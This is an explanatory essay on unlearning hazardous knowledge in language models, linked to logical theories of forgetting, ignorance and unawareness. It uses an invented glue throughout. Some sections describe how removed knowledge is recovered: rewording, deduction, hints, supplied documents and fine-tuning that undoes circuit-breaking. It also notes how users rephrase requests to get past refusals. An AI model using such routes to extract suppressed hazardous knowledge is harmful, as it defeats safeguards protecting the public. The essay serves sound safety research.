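# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models: ignorance, unawareness and resistance to indirect questions

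## Ignorance, unawareness and indirect questions

Knowledge removal is the attempt to leave a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, without certain knowledge. The usual targets are facts that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers mostly judge success by asking the model questions on the subject and counting the right answers. But a model can lack an answer in more than one way, and logicians drew the relevant distinction years before such chatbots existed.

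In *Introspective forgetting* (2009), van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues contrast two people who have forgotten something. One no longer knows which key fits the office door, but knows that one of them does and can find it by trying each in turn. The other is a film character whose memory of aliens somebody has wiped. This character cannot search for the missing knowledge in the same way, because the question of aliens no longer comes up.

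Ignorance here means that an agent can consider a question but does not know its answer, and may well know that it does not. Unawareness means that the agent does not consider the question at all, so it cannot notice that it lacks the answer. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a logic for idealised agents who become ignorant and know it, and compare it with a different operation that makes agents unaware. Applying the two words to language models is an interpretation, and they then have to describe what a model writes when asked and what it brings up without being asked.

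Suppose an invented glue, Tarnol, bonds wood and metal well but fails in salt water, and a developer wants to remove the fact about salt water from a model. An ignorant model cannot name the liquid that ruins Tarnol, but it can still treat the question as sensible. When a customer wants a glue for a boat, it may suggest finding out what Tarnol can withstand before buying any. Given the same request, an unaware model compares Tarnol with its rivals on strength and drying time and leaves out salt water.

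Whether a developer should prefer ignorance or unawareness depends on the purpose. If the aim is to keep the fact from someone, ignorance has a drawback, because a model that writes "some liquid ruins Tarnol, but I don't know which" has shown the user what to look up. An unaware model doesn't give that hint, but it also gives no warning, so the boat builder who trusts it ends up with a hull that breaks up at sea. An ignorant model may also fail to say that it doesn't know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems sometimes fabricate information, so the model may confidently name the wrong liquid, such as petrol.

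### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake.

During pretraining, the developer trains the network for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and the network gets better at predicting how each text continues. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to improve it in some field or to shape how it answers. Both stages change the same weights. Any information about Tarnol in the finished model is stored as a pattern across a great many weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no separate Tarnol entry to delete. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI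 Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that this entanglement makes it hard to predict what else a removal will damage.

When composing an answer, the model also draws on text that a user types or a search tool fetches, but this text does not change its weights.

Developers commonly keep hazardous knowledge from users by training the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests by itself. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues for hard limits on what models can do, classes this as suppression, meaning that the knowledge stays in the weights but does not show in ordinary answers. A persistent user may still extract that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Models with downloadable weights are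 more vulnerable, because their safeguards are easier to remove and nobody can recall the copies.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing hazardous knowledge from models, because a user who tricks a model past its refusals can get little from it if it lacks that knowledge. But much of this knowledge is also useful to people who defend against attacks and outbreaks, so removing it would make the model less useful to them. Li and colleagues would keep an intact copy of the model for approved users, which leaves the problem of deciding whom to approve.

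A developer can keep certain texts away from a model before or during pretraining, or remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, which is called unlearning. Unlearning methods typically use a forget set, which holds the content to remove, and a retain set, which holds texts on which the model should behave as before. For Tarnol, the forget set might contain product sheets and forum complaints about joints that failed at sea, and the retain set might contain articles on other glues, boats and sea water.

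The choice of retain set affects both how well unlearning works and how precise it is. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers and collected ordinary biology texts to serve as the retain set. But their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because training on similar texts tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed. They settled on Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. This made the removal less precise, so the unlearned model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the WMDP documents as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set.

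### What a score on WMDP can show

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It has become a standard test of whether unlearning has worked. The questions test dangerous knowledge only by proxy, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues had specialists write questions about related knowledge that does little harm alone but that someone with dangerous expertise would probably have. Specialists then flagged anything too sensitive to publish, and two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question.

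Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public set was a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. They ran two models on the withheld questions before and after unlearning, and each time the accuracy was close to the accuracy on the public set. This is some evidence that the proxy is good, but the withheld questions came from the same project and had the same format, so the comparison cannot show how either set relates to what a person could accomplish with the model's help.

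In a typical experiment, researchers want the WMDP score to fall to about 25%, the result of blind guessing, while the score on a general exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 topics, stays the same. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any biology. They responded with a stricter subset of 868 questions, leaving out every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

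A low score is harder to interpret, and here the distinction between ignorance and unawareness matters. An ignorant model would score near chance, but so would a model that has the knowledge and does not show it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. As a check, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the right answers from the unlearned model's internal activity. It did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that their method does more than mask the knowledge. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a linear probe finds only what the network stores in a simple form.

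O'Brien and colleagues found that a low score can be misleading. They tested circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, and the resulting model did badly on the biology questions, as intended. But when they fine-tuned it on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the safeguard quickly failed and the model answered correctly again. Models pretrained without the hazardous texts received the same fine-tuning, and their scores did not change. Since the articles could hardly have taught the biology to one model but not the others, the circuit-broken model must still have had that knowledge when it scored badly.

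A multiple-choice score is even weaker evidence of unawareness than of ignorance, because the question itself names the topic. Asking "Which liquid ruins Tarnol?" with salt water among the options already brings salt water to the model's attention. To test whether the model would think of the topic unprompted, a tester has to set a task in which the topic matters but is not mentioned, as the customer with the boat does unintentionally. The two tests can easily give different results, since a model might answer every question in a Tarnol quiz correctly and still recommend the glue for a hull. Multiple-choice questions also don't allow the answer "I don't know", so they cannot distinguish a model that recognises its gap from one that holds a false belief.

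### Four ways round a removal

Indirect elicitation means obtaining removed knowledge without asking for it directly. It takes four main forms, which differ in what the user must supply.

A reworded question asks for the same fact in other terms. A model that gives no answer to "Which liquid ruins Tarnol?" might still complete the line on the tin that begins "Keep joints away from". The user has added no information, so a correct answer means that the removal blocked one wording of the question but left the fact in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking, after unlearning, whether the effect carries over to other forms of expression.

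A model can deduce a missing fact from other facts it still holds, even if no trace of the missing one remains. Suppose the model has lost everything about Tarnol and salt water but still knows that Tarnol contains the same resin as a certain theatrical glue, and that actors remove that glue with salt water. It can infer the connection from these two harmless facts. Barez and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on unlearning in fields such as chemistry and cybersecurity, where a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from the benign knowledge it kept. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the same difficulty for developers who filter the training texts. Removing the harmless facts as well would prevent the deduction, but it would also take them away from everyone who had a good use for them.

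A hint supplies the topic without the answer. The customer who wants a glue for a boat might add, "Bear in mind where it will spend the summer," which doesn't mention Tarnol. If the model holds the fact and had merely failed to bring it up, the remark may be enough to prompt it. If the fact is gone, the model, like the person with the keys, now has the question but not the answer, though it may make a shrewd guess. Hints therefore mainly threaten unawareness, and an ignorant model could withstand many of them.

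The last route is to give the model the document, either by pasting Tarnol's data sheet into the conversation or by having a search tool find it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, asked with and without the summary. Their models with filtered pretraining data answered well when given the summary. Circuit-breaking was the better defence on this test, as it left models unable to use the passage even when it contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with access to such a search tool could read the results themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for a one-page data sheet, but less obviously right for a large set of technical papers that a novice could not follow alone.

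All four routes work only through text, whereas further training changes the weights and is therefore a different kind of test. Suppose someone fine-tunes the Tarnol model and the fact about salt water returns. If the new texts never mentioned Tarnol or its ingredients, the fact was probably already in the weights but suppressed. If they included the data sheet, the model may have learned the fact afresh. Researchers who run relearning tests therefore look at how quickly the knowledge returns and what training material brought it back.

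Further training also requires access to the model's weights or a developer's fine-tuning service, whereas anyone with a chat window can reword a question. Resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from the field that the filter had excluded, but a single paragraph in the prompt was enough to get the answer from them.

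## How logic defines forgetting a proposition

A developer who removes one fact from a language model has to decide what should happen to everything connected with it. For example, if the developer removes the fact that salt water ruins Tarnol, should the model still advise against using the glue on a hull? Logicians have exact answers to such questions, but only for idealised agents, which accept every conclusion that follows from what they know. Language models often miss such conclusions, so applying these results to them is an interpretation.

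### Knowledge and possible worlds

Logicians start from atoms, basic statements that are either true or false, and write them as p, q or r. Let p be "salt water ruins Tarnol", and imagine a boat builder who has no idea whether it does. A possible-worlds model represents this state of mind with two situations, called worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false. Links connect the worlds the boat builder cannot tell apart. Each world is linked to itself and to the other, because nothing the boat builder knows rules either out. Since salt water does ruin Tarnol, the actual world is the one where p is true.

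With the knowledge operator K, we write Kp for "the agent knows p". Kp is true at a world if p is true at every world it links to. In the boat builder's model, Kp is false because p is false at one of the linked worlds, and K(not p) is false because p is true at the other. The boat builder therefore does not know whether p. This holds at both worlds, so by the definition of K the boat builder also knows that they do not know whether p.

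Most work on forgetting uses the logic S5, in which the links divide the worlds into groups, and each world is linked to every world in its group, including itself. An S5 agent knows only true things, and it always knows whether it knows something. This is a strong idealisation. A chatbot that confidently names petrol as the liquid that ruins Tarnol has a false belief, and logicians model beliefs with a weaker system, KD45, which allows them to be false.

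### Forgetting in ordinary logic

The oldest definition of forgetting applies to statements that do not contain K. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, trace it to George Boole, who described it in 1854 as the elimination of middle terms, and to a 1994 paper by Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter. To forget p in a statement φ, write φ twice, once with p replaced by something trivially true and once with p replaced by something trivially false, and join the two versions with "or":

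Forget(φ, p) = (φ with p true) or (φ with p false)

Suppose φ is "p and q", where q is "Tarnol is unfit for hulls". If p is true, φ reduces to q, and if p is false, φ is a contradiction. "q or a contradiction" is equivalent to q, so the agent loses p and keeps q.

Boole's name for the operation makes sense when p is the middle term in a chain of implications. Let r be "Tarnol contains the theatrical resin", and let φ be "r implies p, and p implies q". Then φ reduces to q when p is true and to "not r" when p is false. Joining these two results with "or" gives "r implies q", which no longer contains the middle term. In general, forgetting p gives the strongest consequence of φ that does not depend on p.

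Su and colleagues use forgetting to work out what someone else knows. Alice sends Bob a message, and he sends back an acknowledgement. Once it arrives, Alice knows four facts: she sent the message, Bob received it, he acknowledged it, and the acknowledgement reached her. If she forgets the first and last, which Bob cannot observe, she is left with the two he has observed. Bob can infer from these that Alice sent the message, but not that his acknowledgement arrived.

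The definition fails once statements contain K. The boat builder's ignorance, for example, is "not Kp, and not K(not p)". If p becomes a trivial truth, the first half means that the agent doesn't know a trivial truth, which is false because a trivial truth holds at every world. If p becomes a trivial falsehood, "not p" is a trivial truth, and the second half is false for the same reason. Both versions are contradictions, so joining them with "or" gives another contradiction. Zhang and Zhou (2009) object in *Knowledge Forgetting* that an agent's knowledge should not become inconsistent because it forgot something. The contradiction arises because the definition gives p the same value in every world, whereas an agent is ignorant of p precisely when p has different values in the worlds it considers possible.

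### Introspective forgetting

*Introspective forgetting*, the 2009 paper with the office keys, avoids this problem by changing the model instead of the statement. Suppose the boat builder knows both p and q. A single world represents this, with p and q true in it. To make the boat builder forget whether p:

1. Make three copies of the model.
2. Leave one copy unchanged. Make p true at every world of another copy and false at every world of the remaining one. All other atoms keep their values.
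3. Link two worlds, whichever copies they are in, if the original model had a link between the worlds they came from.
4. Take the actual world from the unchanged copy.

At every world of the enlarged model, the agent considers possible at least one world from the copy where p is false and at least one from the copy where p is true, so it knows neither p nor "not p". Since this holds at every world the agent considers possible, the agent also knows that it does not know whether p, which makes it ignorant in the full sense.

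*Forgetting complex propositions* (Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can fail only when an agent's knowledge is inconsistent, which S5 rules out. Such an agent considers no world possible, so it counts as knowing everything, and copying its empty set of possibilities three times still leaves it empty.

The unchanged copy adds no possibilities, because each of its worlds duplicates one in another copy. It is there to hold the actual world, where salt water still ruins Tarnol, since forgetting changes only the agent. In the example, the unchanged copy is identical to the one where p is true, so the result amounts to the two-world model from the beginning, with q now true in both worlds.

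Copying every world and changing only p ensures that forgetting p does not also remove knowledge of q. Zhang and Zhou describe an earlier proposal by Chitta Baral and Yan Zhang that instead adds one world where p is false. Nothing fixes the other atoms in that world, so q may be false there too. The boat builder could then forget about salt water and, for no reason, also stop knowing that Tarnol is unfit for hulls.

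### Unawareness forgetting

An agent that knows it does not know whether p still has p in mind. To define a kind of forgetting in which p disappears altogether, logicians need a way of comparing models that ignores p. A bisimulation except on p matches the worlds of two models, including their actual worlds, so that:

- matched worlds agree on every atom other than p;
- whenever a world in one model has a link to some world, its match in the other model has a link to a matching world;
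- the same holds in the opposite direction.

The two models can have different numbers of worlds. If such a matching exists, the models agree on every statement that does not contain p. This is immediate for atoms, and "and" and "not" cannot introduce a difference. K cannot introduce one either, because every world the agent considers possible in one model has a counterpart in the other.

Zhang and Zhou start from a description of what an agent knows. Forgetting p produces a new description, which is true in exactly those models that match some model of the old description except on p. They call this knowledge forgetting, but "unawareness forgetting" better distinguishes it from the introspective kind.

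In the example, the old description is K(p and q). Leaving out duplicate worlds and ignoring atoms other than p and q, four models match it except on p. The agent knows the value of p in two of them and considers both values possible in the other two. In each pair, p is true in one model and false in the other. In all four models q is true at every world, and everything else they have in common follows from that, so the result is Kq. Introspective forgetting produces only one of these models, the one where p is true and the agent is unsure of it.

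After introspective forgetting, "the agent does not know whether p" is true. After unawareness forgetting, that statement neither follows from the remaining description nor conflicts with it. "Unawareness" is a slightly strained word for this, because the agent has a definite attitude to p in each of the four models. The forgetting removes p only from the description, so a reader cannot infer from it that the agent knows p, doubts p or has noticed a gap. Logicians who want to represent unawareness in the model itself add a separate awareness operator.

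### Four postulates

Zhang and Zhou also characterise forgetting p by conditions that any result should meet. A statement counts as irrelevant to p if it has the same meaning as some statement that does not mention p.

- Weakening: the old description implies the new one.
- Positive persistence: any statement irrelevant to p that followed from the old description still follows.
- Negative persistence: any statement irrelevant to p that did not follow before does not follow now.
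- Irrelevance: the new description is itself irrelevant to p.

Their representation theorem shows that a description meets all four postulates exactly when it is the result of unawareness forgetting. Weakening and irrelevance ensure that the new description is a consequence of the old one that does not depend on p. Positive persistence ensures that it implies every other such consequence. Only the strongest such consequence meets both requirements, and it is unique up to logical equivalence. The proof doesn't need negative persistence, which follows from weakening.

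Introspective forgetting satisfies both persistence postulates but violates the other two. An agent that forgets introspectively learns that it does not know whether p, so the old description does not imply the new one, and the new knowledge is about p. Zhang and Zhou object that such accounts do not always give intuitive results and do not agree with the older definition for statements without K. They are right about the second point, because the older definition turns "p and q" into q, while introspective forgetting leaves p true in the actual world. This disagreement counts against the introspective account only if forgetting should remove every trace of the topic, but the person with the office keys has forgotten something and still has the question in mind.

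### What survives

The two operations preserve exactly the same truths among statements that do not contain p, so they differ only on statements about p. For introspective forgetting, each world of the enlarged model can be matched with the world it came from. The two worlds agree on everything except p, and the rule for linking copies guarantees the matching in both directions, so the matching is a bisimulation except on p. Hence a statement without p is true after introspective forgetting exactly when it was true before. For unawareness forgetting, the persistence postulates ensure that a statement without p follows from the new description exactly when it followed from the old one.

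If this carries over to language models, choosing unawareness over ignorance does not help a developer with questions that don't involve the removed fact. Under either aim, whether the model would still warn a customer against using Tarnol on a hull depends on what else it had learned.

In many cases, the remaining knowledge is easy to compute. Zhang and Zhou prove that if φ contains no K, forgetting p from Kφ gives K applied to the older Forget(φ, p). The agent's knowledge then changes as follows, where p′ means "brine ruins Tarnol".

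| Knowledge before | Knowledge after forgetting p |
|---|---|
| K(p and q) | Kq |
| K(p or q) | nothing |
| K(p implies q) | nothing |
| K(p and (p implies q)) | Kq |
| K((r implies p) and (p implies q)) | K(r implies q) |
| K(p and (p iff p′)) | Kp′ |

In the fourth row, the boat builder knows that salt water ruins Tarnol and that this would make it unfit for hulls. The statement inside K reduces to q when p is true and is a contradiction when p is false, so Kq remains after forgetting p. The boat builder still knows not to use Tarnol on hulls but no longer knows why. If the boat builder had known only the rule "p implies q", as in the third row, nothing would have remained, because the rule is trivially true when p is false.

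This lets a model keep giving safe advice, but it does not put the secret out of reach, because a user who learns that an adhesive suits every kind of woodwork except boats can guess the reason. An agent that has forgotten p cannot deduce it from what it still knows, because an idealised agent by definition knows everything it can deduce. Forgetting p therefore has to break every chain of deduction that leads to p. If the boat builder had known r and "r implies p", forgetting p would leave r and remove the rule. In a language model, breaking these chains takes additional work, which some researchers call deep unlearning.

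The last row of the table shows a limit. The boat builder knows that salt water ruins Tarnol, and that brine ruins it if and only if salt water does. After forgetting p, the boat builder still knows that brine ruins Tarnol. The introspective version gives an even odder result. Because p is now true in some possible worlds and false in others, while p′ is true in all of them, the agent knows p′ but has forgotten that it is equivalent to p.

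An agent that forgets a proposition automatically forgets some rewordings of it. Fernández–Duque and colleagues note that their agents cannot distinguish logically equivalent statements, so an agent that forgets whether p also forgets whether it is false that p is false. But "brine" and "salt water" are not equivalent by logic alone. To remove p′ as well, someone has to list it as a second atom to forget, and the definitions include no method for compiling the list. A forget set for a language model has much the same problem if its texts mention only salt water.

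A card game that Zhang and Zhou use to illustrate forgetting also shows why a list is needed. Five cards, numbered from 1 to 5, lie face down. The player picks up at most three, holds no more than two at a time, and wins if the two held at the end add up to 6 or 7. The player forgets a card's number on discarding it. Under Zhang and Zhou's rules, a player who discards the 2 also forgets that no card still on the table is a 2, and so again considers it possible that the next card is a 2. Forgetting only the atoms about the discarded card would not erase this knowledge, because "no other card is a 2" does not mention that card. Erasing both a fact and its consequence requires forgetting the atoms of both.

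### Forgetting piece by piece

If an agent's knowledge has the form "φ or ψ", forgetting p from φ and from ψ separately and joining the results with "or" gives the same result as forgetting p from the whole. If the knowledge has the form "φ and ψ", forgetting p from each part separately can remove too much.

Zhang and Zhou's printed example of this contains a slip. It pairs "q iff p" with "q iff r", but the second statement doesn't contain p, so it remains whether the statements are taken separately or together, and the two methods agree. The example works with "q iff p" and "p iff r". If the agent forgets p in each statement separately, both become trivial and nothing remains. Taken together, they imply "q iff r", which remains because it doesn't contain p.

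In the Tarnol case, one text might state that the glue is unfit for hulls exactly if salt water ruins it, and another that salt water ruins it exactly if it contains the theatrical resin. An agent that reads both texts and then forgets p still knows that the glue is unfit for hulls exactly if it contains the resin. An agent that reads the texts only after p has been cut from each never makes that connection. Unlearning loosely resembles the first procedure and filtering before training the second, which would be one reason to expect more indirect knowledge to remain after unlearning. The analogy is limited because a real filter usually discards whole documents, and a model may never have combined the two texts.

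### Recovery

An agent that has forgotten something may hear it again. Fernández–Duque and colleagues prove a recovery principle for this case: if the agent knew p, then forgets that p is true, and then hears a truthful announcement of p, every statement that was true before is true again. Here φ stands for any such statement, including one about the agent's own knowledge:

If Kp and φ are true, then φ is true after forgetting p and being told p.

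Their proof uses a simpler operation than the one with three copies. To forget *that* p, as opposed to *whether* p, the agent adds just one copy of its possible worlds, with p false throughout the copy. The announcement then deletes every world where p is false. If the agent knew p, then p is true in all its original worlds, so the announcement removes exactly the worlds that forgetting added. The three-copy version gives the same result for an atom, since the two copies that remain after the announcement are duplicates.

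The principle fails without prior knowledge. The boat builder in the two-world model does not know whether p. After forgetting p and then hearing p announced, the boat builder knows p, so the statement "the agent does not know whether p" is no longer true. The announcement has also deleted one of the original worlds.

An idealised agent who once knew p therefore recovers everything it lost by learning a single true sentence. The boat builder who had forgotten that brine and salt water go together recovers that connection on hearing about salt water, even though nobody mentioned brine. Unawareness forgetting is no more resistant to this. If the old description implied Kp, adding Kp to the new description makes it equivalent to the old one, and the definition contains no separate step in which the agent becomes aware of the topic.

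The principle holds at best partly in language models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a summary placed in the prompt, roughly as the principle would suggest, but their circuit-broken models did not behave this way. Fernández-Duque and colleagues acknowledge that logicians have long disputed whether recovery is a reasonable demand on people.

### Compound statements

To forget whether an atom is true, an agent has to vary one value. A compound statement can be forgotten in more than one way. Someone who knows "p and q" can stop knowing it by doubting p or by doubting q, and the statement gives no basis for choosing between them. Fernández–Duque and colleagues therefore rewrite the statement as a list of minimal conditions joined by "and". They then make one condition false throughout a new copy of the model, leaving all other atoms unchanged. To forget whether the statement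 is true, the agent needs another copy in which the statement's negation is made false in the same way. Something counts as true after the forgetting only if it is true for every choice of conditions.

The choice matters even when the agent had nothing to forget. Suppose the boat builder knows that p implies q but does not know whether "p and q" is true. If forgetting whether "p and q" works by doubting q, the boat builder loses the rule that p implies q and now considers it possible that salt water ruins Tarnol but the glue is still fit for hulls.

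Recovery also becomes less reliable. For example, an agent may know q and know that p is false, forget whether "p or q", and then hear that "p or q" is true. One of the new copies makes the statement true by making p true everywhere. The announcement does not delete that copy, so the agent does not regain the knowledge that p is false. The recovery principle still holds for compound statements when the agent merely forgets that they are true.

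Van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, take a more general view of losing information and study all the ways in which agents could know less than they do. They require every possibility in the old model to have a counterpart in the new one, but not the reverse, so the new model may contain possibilities that the agents had ruled out. Introspective forgetting is one of these changes. In the most extreme case, the new model has a world for every combination of atoms, and nobody knows any contingent fact. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe that there are far more ways to become less informed than to become more informed, which is one reason why "make the agent forget" needs a more precise specification than "tell the agent". They leave the extension to S5 for future work.

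Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, consider a person who gives up a belief because of new evidence. For example, Alice believes she locked her office, and Bob tells her the door might be open. The paper's operation adds possibilities in which her belief is false if she holds it, and otherwise changes nothing. Unlike S5, the logic allows an agent to be mistaken about its own beliefs. This makes it a more plausible starting point for language models, whose reports about what they know can be wrong.

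### Several agents

With more than one agent, a description can include what one agent knows about another's knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper may know that the boat builder does not know about salt water. *Forgetting in Multi-Agent Modal Logics* (Fang, Liu and van Ditmarsch, 2016) extends unawareness forgetting to such descriptions. Because the result must not contain p anywhere, the operation removes the topic from every agent's knowledge at once, so it cannot describe a boat builder who forgets while the shopkeeper remembers.

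The method first rewrites the description as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative, called a canonical formula, states in full which atoms are true and what each agent considers possible, down to a fixed depth of "knows that she knows that". The method then deletes the alternatives that cannot be true and replaces both p and "not p" with a trivial truth wherever they occur. For the agent who does not know whether p, the only claim left is that the agent's beliefs are consistent, whereas the older definition gave a contradiction.

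The deletion step is essential. In a logic of knowledge, p cannot be false while the agent considers only p-worlds possible, because nobody can know a falsehood. If an alternative describing this situation stayed in the list, replacing p and "not p" would turn it into a trivial truth, and the whole description would rule nothing out.

Fang and colleagues prove that the method works for six standard logics, including S5, KD45 and T. It is not guaranteed to give a result in two others, K4 and S4. S4 agents know what they know but may fail to notice what they do not know, and some descriptions of them have no strongest consequence without p that can be written as a single statement. The lack of self-knowledge alone does not explain this, because the method works for T, which guarantees neither kind of introspection.

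Forgetting is more complicated when agents pool what they know. If the shopkeeper knows that Tarnol contains the theatrical resin and the boat builder knows that salt water dissolves that resin, together they know that Tarnol contains a resin that salt water dissolves, though neither knows this alone. Logicians call this distributed knowledge. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (Wang and Fang, 2026) shows that forgetting p still always has a result in the six logics once distributed knowledge is added. But for S5, KD45 and K45, replacing p and "not p" can give the wrong answer. The correct result may need deeper nesting than the original. For a description with k + 1 layers of knowledge, Wang and Fang construct a result with 2k + 1, so three layers can become five.

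### The cost of computing the result

Even where a result exists, it may be too long to write down. Under the older definition, removing an atom doubles the number of copies of the statement, so forgetting ten atoms can produce 1,024 copies before any simplification. For S5 with one agent, Zhang and Zhou point to an algorithm whose output can be exponentially longer than the original description. *The Size of Interpolants in Modal Logics* (2025) describes the question of whether a much shorter result is always possible as a major open problem, even for statements without K.

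The method of Fang and colleagues requires far more computation. With one agent and one atom, their definition allows 2 canonical formulas with no layers of knowledge, 8 with one layer and 512 with two. With three layers, it allows 2 to the power of 513, a number with 155 digits. Many of these formulas describe impossible situations, but the method still has to find and discard them. Fang and colleagues call their method impractical.

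Restricting what the agent can know makes the problem more manageable. For example, *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* (2015) shows that if a body of knowledge consists of Horn rules, such as "if r and p, then q", the result of forgetting an atom can also be written with Horn rules. Su and colleagues instead store only the background facts and a list of what each agent can observe, without building the possible worlds. This can save a lot of memory, but checking whether an agent knows something is then computationally hard in general.

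## Knowledge an agent holds but is not aware of

Unawareness forgetting deletes p from the description of what an agent knows, so it cannot describe an agent that still holds p but never thinks of it. A language model that passes a quiz on Tarnol but still recommends the glue for a hull seems to be such an agent. Logicians represent this case by keeping p in the logical model and recording separately whether the agent has it in mind.

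### Implicit and explicit knowledge

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) introduced several logics for people and machines with limited reasoning. In one of them, an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In his survey *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) describes the fuller 1988 version of their paper as the first formal approach to modelling awareness.

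An awareness model is a possible-worlds model with one addition: each world comes with a list of the statements the agent is aware of there. This gives three operators:

- Ip, implicit knowledge: the operator K under a new name, so p is true at every world the agent considers possible.
- Ap, awareness: p is on the agent's list.
- Ep, explicit knowledge: Ip and Ap are both true.

Much of the later work uses a simpler list that contains only atoms. The agent is then aware of a statement exactly when it is aware of every atom in it, so an agent that can think about p can also think about "not p".

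Suppose the boat builder considers only one world possible, where p (salt water ruins Tarnol) and q (Tarnol is unfit for hulls) are both true, but has only q on the list. The boat builder then knows q explicitly and p only implicitly. The boat builder does not explicitly know "p or q", although it follows from q, or even "p or not p", because both contain p, which is not on the list. An ignorant agent knows that it does not know whether p, but this boat builder cannot explicitly know any statement about knowing p, since that statement would also contain p.

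Adding p to the list, without changing the worlds or links, makes Ep true at once. Mentioning salt water is enough for the boat builder to know explicitly that it ruins Tarnol, even though nobody has said so. In general, an agent that implicitly knows p will explicitly know it once it becomes aware of p. But van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2013) point out in *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation* that the agent cannot be aware of this rule beforehand, since the rule mentions p.

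Schipper doubts that implicit knowledge is really knowledge. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unaware of it. Some logicians reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent would know if it were aware, but Schipper objects that becoming aware may change the agent's state of mind in other ways too. The models also include implicit knowledge that can never become explicit. The boat builder is unaware of p at every world the boat builder considers possible, and so implicitly knows "I am unaware of p", but becoming aware of p makes that statement false. A plain fact about glue avoids this problem, as long as becoming aware changes only the list.

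The list also may not fully keep p out of the agent's explicit reasoning. Suppose the boat builder implicitly knows p and "p implies q", but is aware only of q. Then q is true at every world the boat builder considers possible, so it counts as explicit knowledge, even if it can be derived only from p, which the boat builder never thinks of. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, criticise the definition for counting such conclusions as explicit knowledge. In their own logic, explicit knowledge still requires both implicit knowledge and awareness, but these are not always enough.

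### A difference the agent cannot see

The language of implicit knowledge can also express differences that the agent cannot notice. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show this with two models that have the same three worlds, s, t and u. At s the agent considers only t possible, and at t only u. The agent is aware of p at s but not at t or u. In the first model p is true at all three worlds, and in the second it is false only at u.

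These links are not those of S5, and the agent can be wrong about its own situation. At s it is aware of p, but it believes it is at t, where it cannot think about p. The value of p at u should make no difference to an agent at t, so the two models should look the same to the agent at s.

| Statement, evaluated at s | p true at u | p false at u |
|---|---|---|
| Ep | true | true |
| E(Ep) | false | false |
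| E(Ip) | true | false |
| E(Ep), once the agent is aware of p everywhere | true | false |

Ep is true in both models because the agent is aware of p at s and p is true at t. E(Ep) is false in both because at t the agent is unaware of p and so does not explicitly know it. The models differ in the third row. Ip requires no awareness at t and is true there exactly when p is true at u, so in only one model does the agent at s explicitly know that it implicitly knows p. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues construct a similar pair of models with two agents and S5 links, so this difference does not depend on one-way links.

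Van Ditmarsch and colleagues adapt bisimulation, the step-by-step matching of worlds, to define exactly when two models look the same to an agent. They start with a set of atoms to compare. A standard bisimulation uses this set throughout and matches worlds and links as before, but matched worlds must also agree on which of these atoms each agent is aware of. An awareness bisimulation differs only after following an agent's link out of a world, when it compares only those atoms that the agent was aware of in that world.

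In the example, the comparison begins at s with the atom p. The agent is aware of p at s, so the two versions of t must agree on p, and they do. The agent is unaware of p at t, so no atoms remain to compare at u, and the difference there does not count. The two models are therefore awareness bisimilar at s, but they are not standard bisimilar, because a standard bisimulation still compares p at u. The matching used to define unawareness forgetting leaves out p everywhere from the start, whereas awareness bisimulation drops p only at the point where the agent becomes unaware of it.

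If every world links to only finitely many others, two models are standard bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same statements about implicit knowledge and awareness, and awareness bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same statements about explicit knowledge and awareness. The logic of implicit knowledge is therefore strictly more expressive than the logic of explicit knowledge, as the third row of the table illustrates.

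The last row shows that once the agent is aware of p everywhere, a statement about explicit knowledge alone distinguishes the models. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that when the language can describe changes of awareness, the logic of explicit knowledge becomes as expressive as the logic of implicit knowledge.

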